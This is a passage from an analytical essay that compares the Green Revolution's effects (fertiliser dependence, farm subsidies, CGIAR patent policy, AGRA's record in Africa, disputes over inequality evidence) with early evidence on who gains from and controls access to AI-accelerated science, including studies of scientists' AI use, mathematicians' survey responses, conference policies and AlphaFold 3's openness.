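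So far the shock has been expensive, but it has not caused a general food shortage. In July the Indian government said that 15 of 20 ships carrying fertiliser and raw materials to India had passed safely through the strait, and that it had found urea in countries from Vietnam to the Netherlands (The Hitavada's *15 ships carrying fertilizer, raw materials cross Strait of Hormuz safely* (2026)). The government had a reason to sound reassuring, but Hindustan Times also reported in August that supplies for the winter crop were on track. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) reports that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels by September, although a sulphur shortage kept phosphate expensive.

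The test isn't over. In late October, analysts still feared smaller harvests (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*). The most vulnerable countries are those that rely heavily on Gulf fertiliser and gas, especially in Africa and South Asia, according to Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026) in *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. Many of these countries can't afford to protect their farmers as India does.

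India also depended on other countries for food before the new seeds. In the mid-1960s it relied on American wheat, most of it supplied by the US government. It can buy fertiliser from more places and make much of it at home, so in this respect the new dependence is probably less dangerous than the old one.

### Subsidies and the farmers' lobby

Subsidies can help farmers get started. Between 1982 and 1995, local governments in West Bengal gave out small kits of subsidised seed and fertiliser. *Subsidized Farm Input Programs and Agricultural Performance* attributes almost two-thirds of the growth in farm value added per acre to these kits, far more than to the state's well-known programme for registering tenants.

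The dependence is harmful if farming would not pay without the subsidy, or if nobody can end the subsidy once it costs more than it is worth. Suppose a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of maize and adds 8 kg to the harvest. The farmer gains 3 kg and needs no subsidy. If a war doubles the price of nitrogen, he would lose 2 kg, so a temporary subsidy of a fifth of the new price would let him break even. But on poor soil, where the same nitrogen adds only 4 kg, he needs a subsidy even in a normal year and will stop buying nitrogen when it ends.

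In India, ending support became politically difficult. In *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018), the political scientist Aditya Dasgupta compared election results in districts more and less suited to HYVs, before and after the seeds arrived. He used data from more than 20,000 races between 1957 and 1987 and found that HYVs played a pivotal role in the rise of farmers' parties and the decline of Congress, which had dominated Indian politics since independence.

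Dasgupta explains why in ThePrint's *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party’s decline in India*. The seeds enriched a middle group of farmers, roughly 30 per cent of the population, who had little influence in Congress. These farmers could now afford to organise, and had more reason to. They needed fertiliser, credit and electricity that the government supplied or subsidised. Larger harvests also pushed prices down, so their profits depended on what the government paid for grain. Local councils and cooperatives decided who got many of these supplies, which made even minor elected posts worth contesting.

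Dasgupta checked whether higher incomes alone could have made farmers more active in politics by looking at years of good rain, which also raised rural incomes but did not make farmers need more from the government. Good rain did not have the same political effect, which supports his explanation, although a good monsoon raises incomes for one season and a new seed can raise them for decades. The districts that suited HYVs may also have received more canals and roads after the mid-1960s, which would make it harder to attribute the political change to the seeds alone.

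The study measures who won elections, not whether subsidies became harder to remove, but later events suggest that they did. Parties competed for farmers' votes by offering free electricity for pumping. In 2020 the government passed laws that let private traders buy crops outside the state-regulated markets. Many farmers, especially in Punjab, feared that the guaranteed purchases would eventually end. They camped outside Delhi for about a year in the mass protests described in Scientific American's *Farm Protests in India Are Writing the Green Revolution’s Obituary*, and won the repeal of the laws in 2021.

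These farmers depended on the state, but they had enough power to help bring down governments. Dasgupta regards their rise as a gain for democracy, because it gave a large excluded group a voice and ended one party's dominance. The Breakthrough Institute defends the price guarantees against economists who think India no longer needs them and should grow more valuable crops for export. Taxpayers and people who share Punjab's groundwater bear much of the burden, and they are much less organised than the farmers.

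### Free seed, and the turn to patents

Farmers depended much less on the breeders than on the fertiliser factories. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so saved seed grows into nearly the same plant. If IRRI had closed in 1967, farmers could have kept planting IR8. They would eventually have missed later varieties that resisted new pests and diseases, but many countries had their own breeders. Research dependence would be harmful if an outside institute could stop farmers from using a variety or local scientists from improving it.

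In 1971 donors brought IRRI and several other public centres together in a network called CGIAR. Jefferson, in *When Public Goods Go Private*, describes how the centres gave farmers new varieties for free and considered private ownership contrary to their mission. Maintaining this approach became harder from the 1980s, as countries extended patents to more kinds of plant research, companies took the lead in genetic engineering, and governments cut funding for public research.

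In 1992 CGIAR's leaders accepted that a centre might need a patent to stop a company from claiming the same invention first, or to trade for access to a company's technology. They ruled out patents for profit. In 1994 a panel added that developing countries should get free licences, and guidelines in 1996 kept free release as the normal practice.

By 1998 CGIAR's advisers disagreed sharply about patents. Some wanted the centres to patent widely, because they thought genetically modified crops would advance only with strong legal protection. Others wanted CGIAR to oppose the spread of patents on plants and to work on crops that companies ignored because only poor people would buy them. Jefferson argues that the result was a compromise in which the centres adapted to patents without making them central to their work. CGIAR's 2012 policy allows patents and exclusive contracts when a centre can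 show that they would help it reach the poor.

The centres have not patented much. Between 2012 and 2021 they filed 52 patent applications and seven applications for plant variety rights, which give a breeder control over a new variety. These totals overstate the number of inventions, because one IRRI invention accounted for nine filings. By 2022 only three of the patent applications had succeeded.

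Exclusive contracts are a bigger change. The centres signed 302 of them in the same decade, 273 from 2017 onwards, mostly between seed companies and CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico. Each gives a company the sole right to sell a variety, usually for a limited time or in a limited area. The centre must keep the variety available for non-commercial public research and in food emergencies. Exclusivity may persuade a company to produce and distribute seed that would otherwise stay in a research station. But farmers can then buy that variety from only one seller, which was not true of IR8.

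The centres themselves depend on a few donors. The two largest donors to CGIAR's main fund between 2011 and 2022 were USAID, which gave $1.47 billion, and the Gates Foundation, which gave $991 million. The American government closed USAID in 2025. Free seed protects farmers who already have it, but breeding new varieties still requires funding.

### The attempt to repeat it in Africa

The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set up the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) in 2006 with an initial $150 million, according to *Africa's Green Revolution failed to deliver promised gains, new assessment finds* (Bega, 2026). AGRA promoted commercial seed and fertiliser, and aimed to double the yields and incomes of 30 million farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020. African governments subsidised the same approach, perhaps by more than $1 billion a year.

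Wise (2026), in *Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution*, compared national figures from before AGRA with the latest ones for AGRA's 13 main countries and Senegal. The table shows changes between 2004–06 and 2022–24.

| Country or group | Staple crop yields | Cropland | Number of undernourished people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 AGRA countries | +25% | +46% | +58% |
| Malawi | +78% | +39% | +61% |
| Zambia | +12% | +95% | up by about a third |
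| Kenya | −8% | +36% | roughly doubled |
| Senegal | +73% | +74% | −50% |

AGRA missed its targets. Yields in the 13 countries grew by 1.2 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 1.3 per cent a year of the 12 years before AGRA, even though farmers more than doubled their use of fertiliser. Maize production grew by 139 per cent, but mostly because farmers planted it on 71 per cent more land.

It is much harder to tell whether AGRA made hunger worse. A population growing by 2.6 per cent a year, which is typical of the region, grows by 59 per cent in 18 years. The number of hungry people would therefore have risen by about as much as Wise found even if the hungry share of the population had stayed the same. In most of the 13 countries, this share fell slightly. In sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, the number of undernourished people rose by 60 per cent, so the AGRA countries did about as well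 as the region.

Wise also writes, misleadingly, in his summary that the number of undernourished people nearly doubled in the last six years. His own figures show that it rose by about a fifth in that time, from 31 to 58 per cent above its level when AGRA began.

War and weather also make the comparison harder. Kenya had a severe drought from 2020 to 2023, though Wise points out that many of its yields were already falling. Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso have fought long insurgencies. Senegal was more peaceful, and Wise chose it because it had reduced hunger, so we can't infer from it what would have happened elsewhere without AGRA. It does show that a country can raise yields quickly with little fertiliser, since its farmers used only 14 kg per hectare, about half the AGRA average. But Senegal also expanded its cropland faster than the AGRA countries.

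Wise says he is judging the whole strategy and does not mainly blame AGRA. The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa (AFSA), which campaigns against that strategy, supported his research. But a study commissioned by AGRA's donors also found that AGRA had missed its main goal of improving incomes and food security for 9 million smallholders, according to Mongabay's *Donors must rethink Africa’s flagging Green Revolution, new evaluation shows*. The evaluators did credit AGRA with helping to shape government policy.

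AGRA answered in 2022 that outside factors were so large that "we cannot yet demonstrate direct causality" between its work and farmers' incomes or food security. That is a fair defence against the charge that it caused hunger, but it also means AGRA can't claim credit for the improvements. The same year it dropped "Green Revolution" from its name and shifted towards policy reform. Bega reports that AGRA acknowledged in its own 20-year review, released in August 2026, that farmers are not prospering.

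The Gates Foundation gave AGRA another $200 million in 2022, while the Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding AGRA's core work. In October 2026 a group of African faith leaders asked the Gates Foundation for reparations, and its chief executive, Mark Suzman, offered them a meeting with his staff. Wise describes the exchange in *Bill Gates’s African Miracle That Wasn’t* (Jacobin, 2026).

To measure AGRA's effect, researchers would need to follow similar farmers inside and outside its programmes for many years. AGRA spent about a billion dollars and could have afforded a better test than the one it ran. It compared its farmers with others only from 2018 to 2020, and it did not say how it had chosen either group.

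Africa offers clearer evidence about subsidies. Farmers often stop using fertiliser and commercial seed when governments stop paying for them, according to Wise, which suggests that many are in the position of the farmer on poor soil. Zambian farmers use 71 kg of fertiliser per hectare, the most of any AGRA country, yet their maize yields have risen by only 14 per cent. According to AFSA's *Twenty Years of the Green Revolution in Africa*, Zambia spends up to 72 per cent of its farm budget on a single package of subsidised inputs. If that is right, little is left for irrigation, roads or research that might help farmers manage without it. Subsidies don't always work this badly, since Malawi used the same approach and raised maize yields by 80 per cent.

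### Relying on fewer crops

Planting fewer crops or varieties is harmful if one disease or drought can destroy most of the harvest. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids had inherited the same weakness to it. Most modern *indica* rices share the same broken gene, which makes them short, but this is dangerous only if the gene also makes them vulnerable to the same pest. Indian harvests became steadier in most states after the new seeds arrived, partly because irrigation protected them from drought.

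Most African farmers don't have that protection. In the AGRA countries, millet and sorghum, which tolerate drought well, fell from 25 to 17 per cent of cropland, while maize and rice rose from 17 to 20 per cent. A drought in 2024 ruined much of Zambia's maize, and the African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaign group, partly blamed policies that had encouraged farmers to rely on maize. A bad enough drought would have damaged millet too, but probably less.

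### What the seeds required and what governments added

The seeds needed more nitrogen, but policy determined how much of it farmers wasted, where the country bought it and who paid when the price rose. The seeds also gave farmers the money and the motive to defend guaranteed prices and permanent subsidies, though the seeds required neither.

Breeders and governments both favoured a few cereals, so they share responsibility for the narrower range of crops. Farmers who used the original seeds were unusually independent of the people who had developed them. The later move towards exclusive contracts came from patent law and a shortage of public money.

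Dasgupta's findings suggest that a policy's timing matters as much as its design. A government that wants a subsidy to be temporary should set the end date before the first big harvests, because the farmers who benefit will soon be organised enough to keep the subsidy.

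## How the farming disputes were settled, and which were not

For about twenty years, most social scientists who wrote about the new seeds thought they harmed the rural poor. *Why were So Many Social Scientists Wrong about the Green Revolution?* (Orr, 2012) traces much of the early criticism to a United Nations project that studied 15 developing countries between 1970 and 1974 and led to Griffin's book on agrarian change. Even IRRI's economists believed the critics at first. Robert Herdt joined the institute in 1973 to find out why small farmers were not planting the new rice, but when he went to central Luzon, he found that they were.

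Opinion of the Green Revolution became more favourable in the late 1980s, after researchers returned to villages first surveyed in the 1970s, as Hazell and Ramasamy did in North Arcot. Michael Lipton, a prominent critic, also published a more favourable book with Longhurst in 1989. Orr calls it a recantation, but that slightly overstates the change, because Lipton and Longhurst still argued that higher food prices could cancel what labourers gained from higher wages.

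Some of the evidence had been available for about ten years by then. *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (Prahladachar, 1982) warned that most Indian studies covered wheat and rice, in districts the government had chosen for intensive support, during the first few years. In 17 of 20 areas that research centres surveyed between 1966 and 1969, large farmers were significantly more likely to have adopted high-yielding varieties (HYVs). But a 1975–76 survey of 25,000 farmers found no clear link between farm size and the area of HYV rice in 14 of 17 states. In Bangladesh, a 1977 census found that small farmers irrigated 16 per cent of their land and large farmers 10 per cent.

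Some people never changed their minds, or never updated their sources. The *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report*, a regional volume of the IAASTD assessment, still cites Frankel's 1971 book and Griffin's for the claim that the seeds increased inequality. Das, in *The Green Revolution and Poverty*, criticises Lipton and others for ignoring class and for treating the link between technology and poverty as necessary. Many defenders would now agree that the link is not necessary, since they also say that the result depended on credit, land rights and water.

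### What 307 studies concluded

Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, tried to settle the argument by counting how many published studies reached each conclusion. *An Assessment of the Impact of Agricultural Research in South Asia*, a 2008 review by Peter Hazell, reports that Freebairn examined 307 studies. Of these, 40 per cent concluded that income inequality had risen in the areas that adopted the seeds, 12 per cent that it had stayed the same or fallen, and 48 per cent reached no conclusion. About three-quarters of the studies that reached a conclusion found rising inequality.

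Studies' conclusions depended partly on who did them and how. Studies of Asia were more favourable than studies of other regions, and within the Asian literature, Asian authors were more favourable than foreigners. For example, *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes* (Chaudhry, 1982) concluded that in Pakistan the seeds had narrowed the gaps between small and large farms and between poorer and richer farming regions. Asian authors may have known the villages better, or they may have been closer to the governments that promoted the seeds, but we can't tell which from a count of conclusions.

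Local case studies gave the most favourable results, and broad essays about whole economies gave the least favourable. Later studies were no more favourable than earlier ones, which counts against the view that small farmers caught up. Hazell replies that Freebairn left out studies that revisited the same places, including Hazell's own. This objection is fair because those studies were the best placed to detect catching up, but there were few of them. Several of the Bangladeshi studies also came out five years or more after the fieldwork, so a paper from the mid-1980s might describe farming in the 1970s.

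Counting studies also gives a thesis on one village the same weight as a national survey. If most researchers went to similar places, the 307 studies can share the same bias. Nearly all of the studies measured inequality rather than poverty, so a study could record a worse result even where labourers had gained.

### Why the forecasts for Bangladesh failed

Critics expected the new rice to turn Bangladesh's small farmers and tenants into landless labourers. By 2000 the new varieties covered 64 per cent of the rice area, small farmers planted them on a larger share of their land than big farmers did, and big farms had become fewer and smaller. Land and income were more unequally distributed than before, but the share of people in poverty had fallen. Orr examined 14 studies to find out why so many researchers had expected a different outcome.

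Ten of the 14 were village studies, and most of those were PhD theses. Bangladesh has more than 65,000 villages, and nearly two-thirds of the main village studies came from five of its 19 districts. In *A Quiet Violence*, which became famous, Betsy Hartmann and James Boyce described a landlord who used a new deep tube well to raise rents and buy land from small farmers. They wrote that the same thing had happened in thousands of villages across the north-west. An unpublished survey of the region five years later found no bias towards big farmers in access to these wells, except in the district where Hartmann and Boyce had worked. They had probably described their own village accurately.

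However, village studies often got the facts right. They found that tenants adopted the seeds as readily as owners and that small farmers had similar access to irrigation, and later surveys confirmed both findings. Freebairn also found that local studies were more favourable than broad essays, so the bigger mistake was probably what people inferred from a few villages.

Researchers also misjudged the plants. IR8 succeeded elsewhere because it was short and insensitive to day length. But Bangladesh's main rice crop grows in monsoon floodwater, where a short plant can drown, and it needs sensitivity to day length to flower before the winter cold. Bangladeshi breeders released a good variety for shallow floods, BR11, in 1980, but in thirty years they never released one for deep water. Some critics blamed the slow spread of HYVs on landlords who preferred moneylending to investment. A nationwide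 survey in 1987 found that flooding, rainfall and salinity affected their spread in the wet season more than farm size, tenancy or credit did.

Many critics based their expectations on history. Some drew on Lenin's account of nineteenth-century Russia, where rich peasants became capitalist farmers while poor ones lost their land. Others had in mind the English landlords who enclosed common fields. Punjab, with its tractors and evictions, seemed to be following the same course. In these models the distribution of land decided everything else, but policy could change too. In 1987 the government lifted restrictions on importing small pump engines, and cheap Chinese engines were imported in large numbers. By 2000 one farmer in six owned a shallow tube well.

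Orr is sometimes too quick to declare the critics refuted. Atiur Rahman concluded in 1986 that the new farming had brought half the villagers to "utter ruin". In Rahman's data, 61 per cent of small landowners in an irrigated village had lost land since 1951, compared with 52 per cent in a village with little irrigation. Orr treats this as no difference because it is not statistically significant, but with only 103 households a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. Much of the period also preceded the new seeds. The figures don't support Rahman's conclusion, but they don't show that small landowners were safe either.

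The two sides were also asking different questions. IRRI's economists wanted to know whether small farmers could use the technology, and critics wanted to know who ended up with the income. A survey in 1981–83 shows how both could be right. Small farmers had equal access to irrigation, but it was associated with farm incomes 22 per cent higher for them and 34 per cent higher for big farmers. Hardly anyone asked villagers what they thought, but one landless labourer said of the irrigated dry-season crop, "Without the Boro we would all have died!"

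### Ruttan's distinction between seeds and machines

In *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, Ruttan argues that critics confused the effects of seeds with those of machines. A farmer can buy seed and fertiliser in whatever amount his field needs, but he has to buy a whole tractor. Machines therefore favour large farms, while improved crops benefit from the careful work of a family on its own land.

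An IRRI-coordinated project in 36 Asian villages supports the distinction. Farm size significantly affected HYV adoption in only one village, where land was very unequally distributed, and on average small farmers adopted slightly faster. Large farmers were clearly ahead in buying tractors, and many had started buying them before the new seeds arrived.

Ruttan also warns against judging a technology by its first years, when early adopters are still selling at the old prices. Researchers who measure incomes then may mistake a temporary advantage for a permanent one.

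The distinction between seeds and machines is less clear in practice, because HYVs often needed a pump. Small farmers managed by forming irrigation groups, buying water from their neighbours and, later, buying cheap engines. If they had been unable to do so, the seeds would have favoured large farms even though they could be bought in small amounts. It is therefore safer to judge a technology by the part of the package that is hardest to buy in small amounts.

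### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early village surveys | Who adopts first, and what stops the others | Late adopters, other villages, price changes |
| Repeat surveys of the same villages | Whether late adopters catch up | Families who left, unusual weather in either year |
| National surveys | Whether a village is typical | How people obtain land, credit and water |
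| Simulations | Effects through prices and trade, including on people without the seeds | Anything left out of the model |
| Natural experiments | The effect of greater exposure to the seeds | Effects that reached everybody |
| Satellites | How much water a whole region loses | Who pumped it and why, and losses before 2002 |

Comparing places with and without the seeds can mislead in opposite directions. Suppose grain prices fall, as in the earlier example, and one village plants HYVs while its neighbour can't. For every 100 rupees they used to earn, the first now earns 105 and the second 75. A researcher who compares them afterwards finds that the first earns 40 per cent more, although it gained only 5 per cent and the second lost a quarter of its income.

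The same comparison can underestimate the effect on wages. If labourers move from the second village to the first until the daily wage has risen from 10 rupees to 12 in both, the researcher finds no difference, although everybody earns a fifth more. Gollin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing countries, since most migration and much trade in grain take place within a country. But national income does not subtract the groundwater that farmers use up.

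Hazell points out that many poor people grow some food, buy some and also work for wages, so the same family can gain from cheaper rice and lose from lower pay. He attributes much of the controversy to studies that looked at only part of a household's income.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of the favourable evidence came from people connected to CGIAR, the network that includes IRRI. Evenson and Gollin wrote their 2001 evaluation for CGIAR's own impact assessment panel. In 2018, Gollin and colleagues disclosed that he was then chairing that panel. Orr worked for ICRISAT, another CGIAR centre. USAID, which had promoted the seeds, paid for the publication of Prahladachar's review.

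Money also influenced the choice of method. A doctoral student could afford to study a village or two. The research centres led the move to national surveys because their budgets were growing; IRRI's quadrupled in real terms between 1972 and 1980. The surveys that ended the Bangladeshi debate therefore depended heavily on organisations with an interest in the answer, and few outsiders could afford to repeat them. This doesn't make the surveys wrong, and donors had pushed IRRI to study inequality partly because of the critics.

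Critics had commitments too. Some had come to Bangladesh hoping for land reform or revolution, and many did their fieldwork in a decade of famine, falling wages and military coups. One later admitted that his belief in the Marxist account had made it hard to change his mind. Marion Glaser wrote that she had expected to find new forms of exploitation, but her research added to the evidence that small farmers' irrigation groups could keep control of their farming.

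Findings that go against the author's interests or expectations therefore deserve extra weight. Examples include Glaser's finding and the admission by IFPRI, itself a CGIAR centre, that the income gap between regions usually widened.

### Which disputes are settled

Few researchers now doubt that HYVs raised yields well above those of the old varieties, or that most small farmers with suitable land and water adopted them. It is also settled that north-west India is using up its groundwater. In each case, researchers using different methods reached the same conclusion.

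Other answers hold only under certain conditions. Labourers and small farmers in well-watered areas usually gained, but farmers who could not use the seeds and sold more grain than they bought often lost. Higher yields saved land worldwide, though not always in regions that exported crops and had forest to clear. Dependence on fertiliser was dangerous mainly where a few sellers controlled the supply. Groundwater fell fastest where farmers in dry regions grew rice with cheap power and no limits on pumping.

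The remaining disputes are mostly about the size of the seeds' effects. Researchers disagree about how much the seeds added to national income, how many hectares they spared from farming, and how much of Punjab's water loss they caused. They also disagree about whether the seeds increased inequality overall. These questions are harder because each requires an estimate of what people and governments would have done without the seeds.

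The effect on diets is also unresolved. A 1977 study of India's six main wheat states, cited in Hazell's review, found that the new wheat increased the supply of both calories and protein despite the loss of some pulses. In Bangladesh, however, the real price of rice fell between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while foods richer in vitamins and minerals became more expensive.

### What to measure for AI-accelerated science, and from when

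Farming research got the timing wrong in both directions. Many researchers judged the distribution of gains within a few years, when large farmers were still ahead. Satellites began to measure the loss of groundwater only in 2002, more than thirty years after the seeds arrived. An assessment of AI-accelerated science should record resource use from the start, because nobody can go back and measure it later, and should follow the same people for long enough to see whether late users catch up. It would need to cover at least the following:

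- **Results that people use.** These include treatments that reach patients and materials that manufacturers adopt. AlphaFold's user numbers, like IRRI's adoption figures, show only access.
- **People without the technology.** Researchers who can't afford the best systems may lose grants and jobs to those who can, as farmers without HYVs lost income when prices fell.
- **The hardest part to divide.** Anybody can buy a small amount of time on an AI model, but training the model or testing a drug may require resources that only a few organisations have.
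- **What happens when access ends.** Evaluators could record whether laboratories can continue their work after a provider raises its price or withdraws a model.
- **Local resource use.** They should measure water and electricity in each river basin and power grid, and include the products that come from AI's discoveries as well as the computing.

Funders could also run a better experiment than farming ever had by assigning extra AI access by lottery among laboratories that apply for it. This would avoid the bias that arises because the most ambitious scientists adopt AI first, but the results could still mislead in the same way as the comparison of the two villages. Suppose journals accept 1,000 papers a year however many they receive, and half the laboratories win the lottery. If the winners' share rises from 500 papers to 700, they will seem more than twice as productive as the losers,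 though journals are publishing no more papers than before. Evaluators would need to compare whole fields as well, as Gollin and colleagues compared whole crops.

Evaluators need records from before AI was in general use to make that comparison. It is too late to collect new ones in mathematics, so they will have to rely on old publications and what people remember. They could start collecting records now in much of biomedicine, where experiments still limit the pace of research. They can check Amodei's forecast five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, because that is the period he specified. A final judgement would take longer, since most of the gain from high-yield varieties came after their first ten years.

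AI companies hold most of the data on who uses their systems and for what, which puts them in much the same position as IRRI in the 1970s. Outside researchers would need access to those data, and funding from someone other than the companies. Before they see the results, they should also publish which findings would count against their initial view.

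## Who gains from AI-accelerated science so far, and who controls access to it?

AI companies hold the best records of who uses their systems, but anyone can study published papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such study. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and *Nature* has accepted it.

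### What 41 million papers show about scientists who use AI

The researchers trained a language model called BERT to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether the work had used AI. The training examples were papers from AI journals and conferences and a random sample of ordinary papers. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing BERT's answers. Compared with their labels, BERT scored 0.875, where 1 means it missed no AI papers and raised no false alarms. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the full collection.

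Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 60 per cent more per paper. Young scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for those who did not.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers classified scientists. They counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do so. If 0.75 per cent of papers used AI at random, a scientist with one paper would have a 0.75 per cent chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which deals with some of this problem, but they accept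 that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Teams that used AI also averaged 31 per cent fewer junior members than other teams (1.99 compared with 2.89), but only 11 per cent fewer senior members. Young scientists who joined an AI team may have advanced faster, but there were fewer places for them. Farm labourers faced a similar problem when a landowner bought a tractor. It is unclear from these figures whether AI replaced junior members or whether small teams were more likely to use it.

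The researchers measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely samples of AI papers and of other papers spread across that space. The AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less widely. Scientists had mostly used AI where data was already plentiful, so questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, received less attention.

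The comparison is between two groups of papers, not between science before and after AI. AI papers are only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5 per cent. The finding is better read as a warning about what could happen if most scientists chose their topics the way AI users have.

Hao and colleagues also report that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22 per cent. They measured engagement by how often papers that cited the same earlier work also cited each other, and compared earlier work that used AI with earlier work that didn't. People who build on a discovery in a new field usually build on each other's work too. But more of those who build on popular AI papers seem to work separately, and some produce nearly the same paper without noticing.

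Most of the AI in these papers was older software for finding patterns in data, and the researchers call their analysis of language models preliminary. They left out mathematics and computer science, where AI has since produced its most striking results. BERT also can't detect a biologist who uses a chatbot without mentioning it in the abstract. This omission matters because *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 scientists by OpenAI researchers, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's ChatGPT use.

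Use has also grown quickly. The share of maths preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, that acknowledge AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By August, 6 per cent of maths preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge a language model. The study of 41 million papers therefore shows who gained when AI was one more way to analyse data, but not who gains when an AI system finds the result itself.

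### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians already work under those conditions. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. The table combines the survey's main result with figures that *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) took from the survey's charts.

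| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Romero calls this what a dying field looks like, but the survey can't support that much because it measured what people expected, not how many left. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. They spread it through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and most respondents were in the United States. Like the early village surveys of farmers, it was also taken in the first years of a change. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, so opinions may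 have worsened since.

By contrast, 98 per cent of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most. Both groups could be right, because discovery can speed up while the people who used to make discoveries lose their prospects, just as India's wheat harvest grew while some farmers without the new seeds lost income.

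Some of the mathematicians had gained from AI. They reported understanding papers faster, finding errors in their own writing and getting stuck less often. One hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish as much as possible, since a long list of results would no longer impress anyone.

Money already affects who can take part. Of the 181 respondents who used a subscription, 62 per cent paid at least partly out of their own pocket, 23 per cent had help from their university and 12 per cent had free access from an AI company. Unequal access to computing power was one of the few concerns that people shared whatever they thought of AI. The problem is much greater in poor countries. At $200 a month, a subscription to a company's best model would cost $2,400 a year, more than the average annual income in Sub-Saharan Africa.

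Several respondents had also become afraid to discuss unfinished work. One described a visiting student who heard a laboratory present a problem and then sent its head an AI-generated proof. Others no longer wanted to list open problems at the end of a paper. If this spreads, people outside the leading departments, including those who can't afford the best models, will lose a free source of ideas.

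### Skill and understanding

In farming, dependence was most dangerous when people had given up what they had relied on before. For scientists, that would mean losing the ability to work without AI. One respondent felt that each time they asked AI to explain an argument, the next one was harder to work through alone. Another could not continue a project for weeks because of an AI-generated paper that its human authors could not explain clearly.

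A field can also lose skill by training fewer people. One mathematician's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do those calculations now, but they gave the beginner a project and a mentor. If senior researchers stop handing out such work, fewer people will learn to do the harder work later. The smaller number of juniors on AI teams is consistent with this, although those teams worked in other sciences and mostly used older tools.

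These accounts describe mathematicians' fears but don't measure how much skill they have lost. Some students may learn more because they can get an answer at once instead of waiting a week for their adviser. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) calls for universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they train and hire mathematicians. If departments kept the examination results, researchers could check whether students who started after 2026 understand less than earlier students did.

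The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has already changed its rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* points out that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the solution or knowing why anyone cared about the problem. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but now lists 1,665. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this bottleneck of attention.

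Each author may now submit at most five papers, which the organisers post publicly with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. An author must also appear in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper just because the talk is poor.

The limit of five reduces the advantage of people who can afford to generate dozens of papers, although a large group can still submit more than a researcher working alone. The video rewards understanding, which can't simply be bought, but it may also penalise nervous speakers and people who are less fluent in English. The organisers call the rules experiments, so they may learn which of these effects is larger.

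### How AlphaFold 3 became easier to use

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, so it was more commercially valuable than earlier versions. DeepMind at first offered it only through a website, while Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of DeepMind, was using it to look for medicines.

Scientists objected that they could not check AlphaFold3's results without its code or trained parameters. DeepMind then released the code for non-commercial use and let academics request the parameters, as Nature reported in an article quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

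Companies still could not use AlphaFold 3, which set off a worldwide race to build a version they could use, according to MIT News. MIT researchers built one called Boltz-1. In October 2025, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University released OpenFold3, which anyone may use to develop drugs, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The software collection *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now includes seven such models under open licences, one of them from the Chinese company ByteDance. Researchers who want AlphaFold 3's own parameters must still ask DeepMind.

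Companies therefore got access from DeepMind's competitors within about a year and a half. Those competitors could copy the tool because DeepMind had published its method and a public archive held many of the protein structures needed for training. A company that kept its method and data secret could protect its lead for longer.

### Open-weight models are a few months behind

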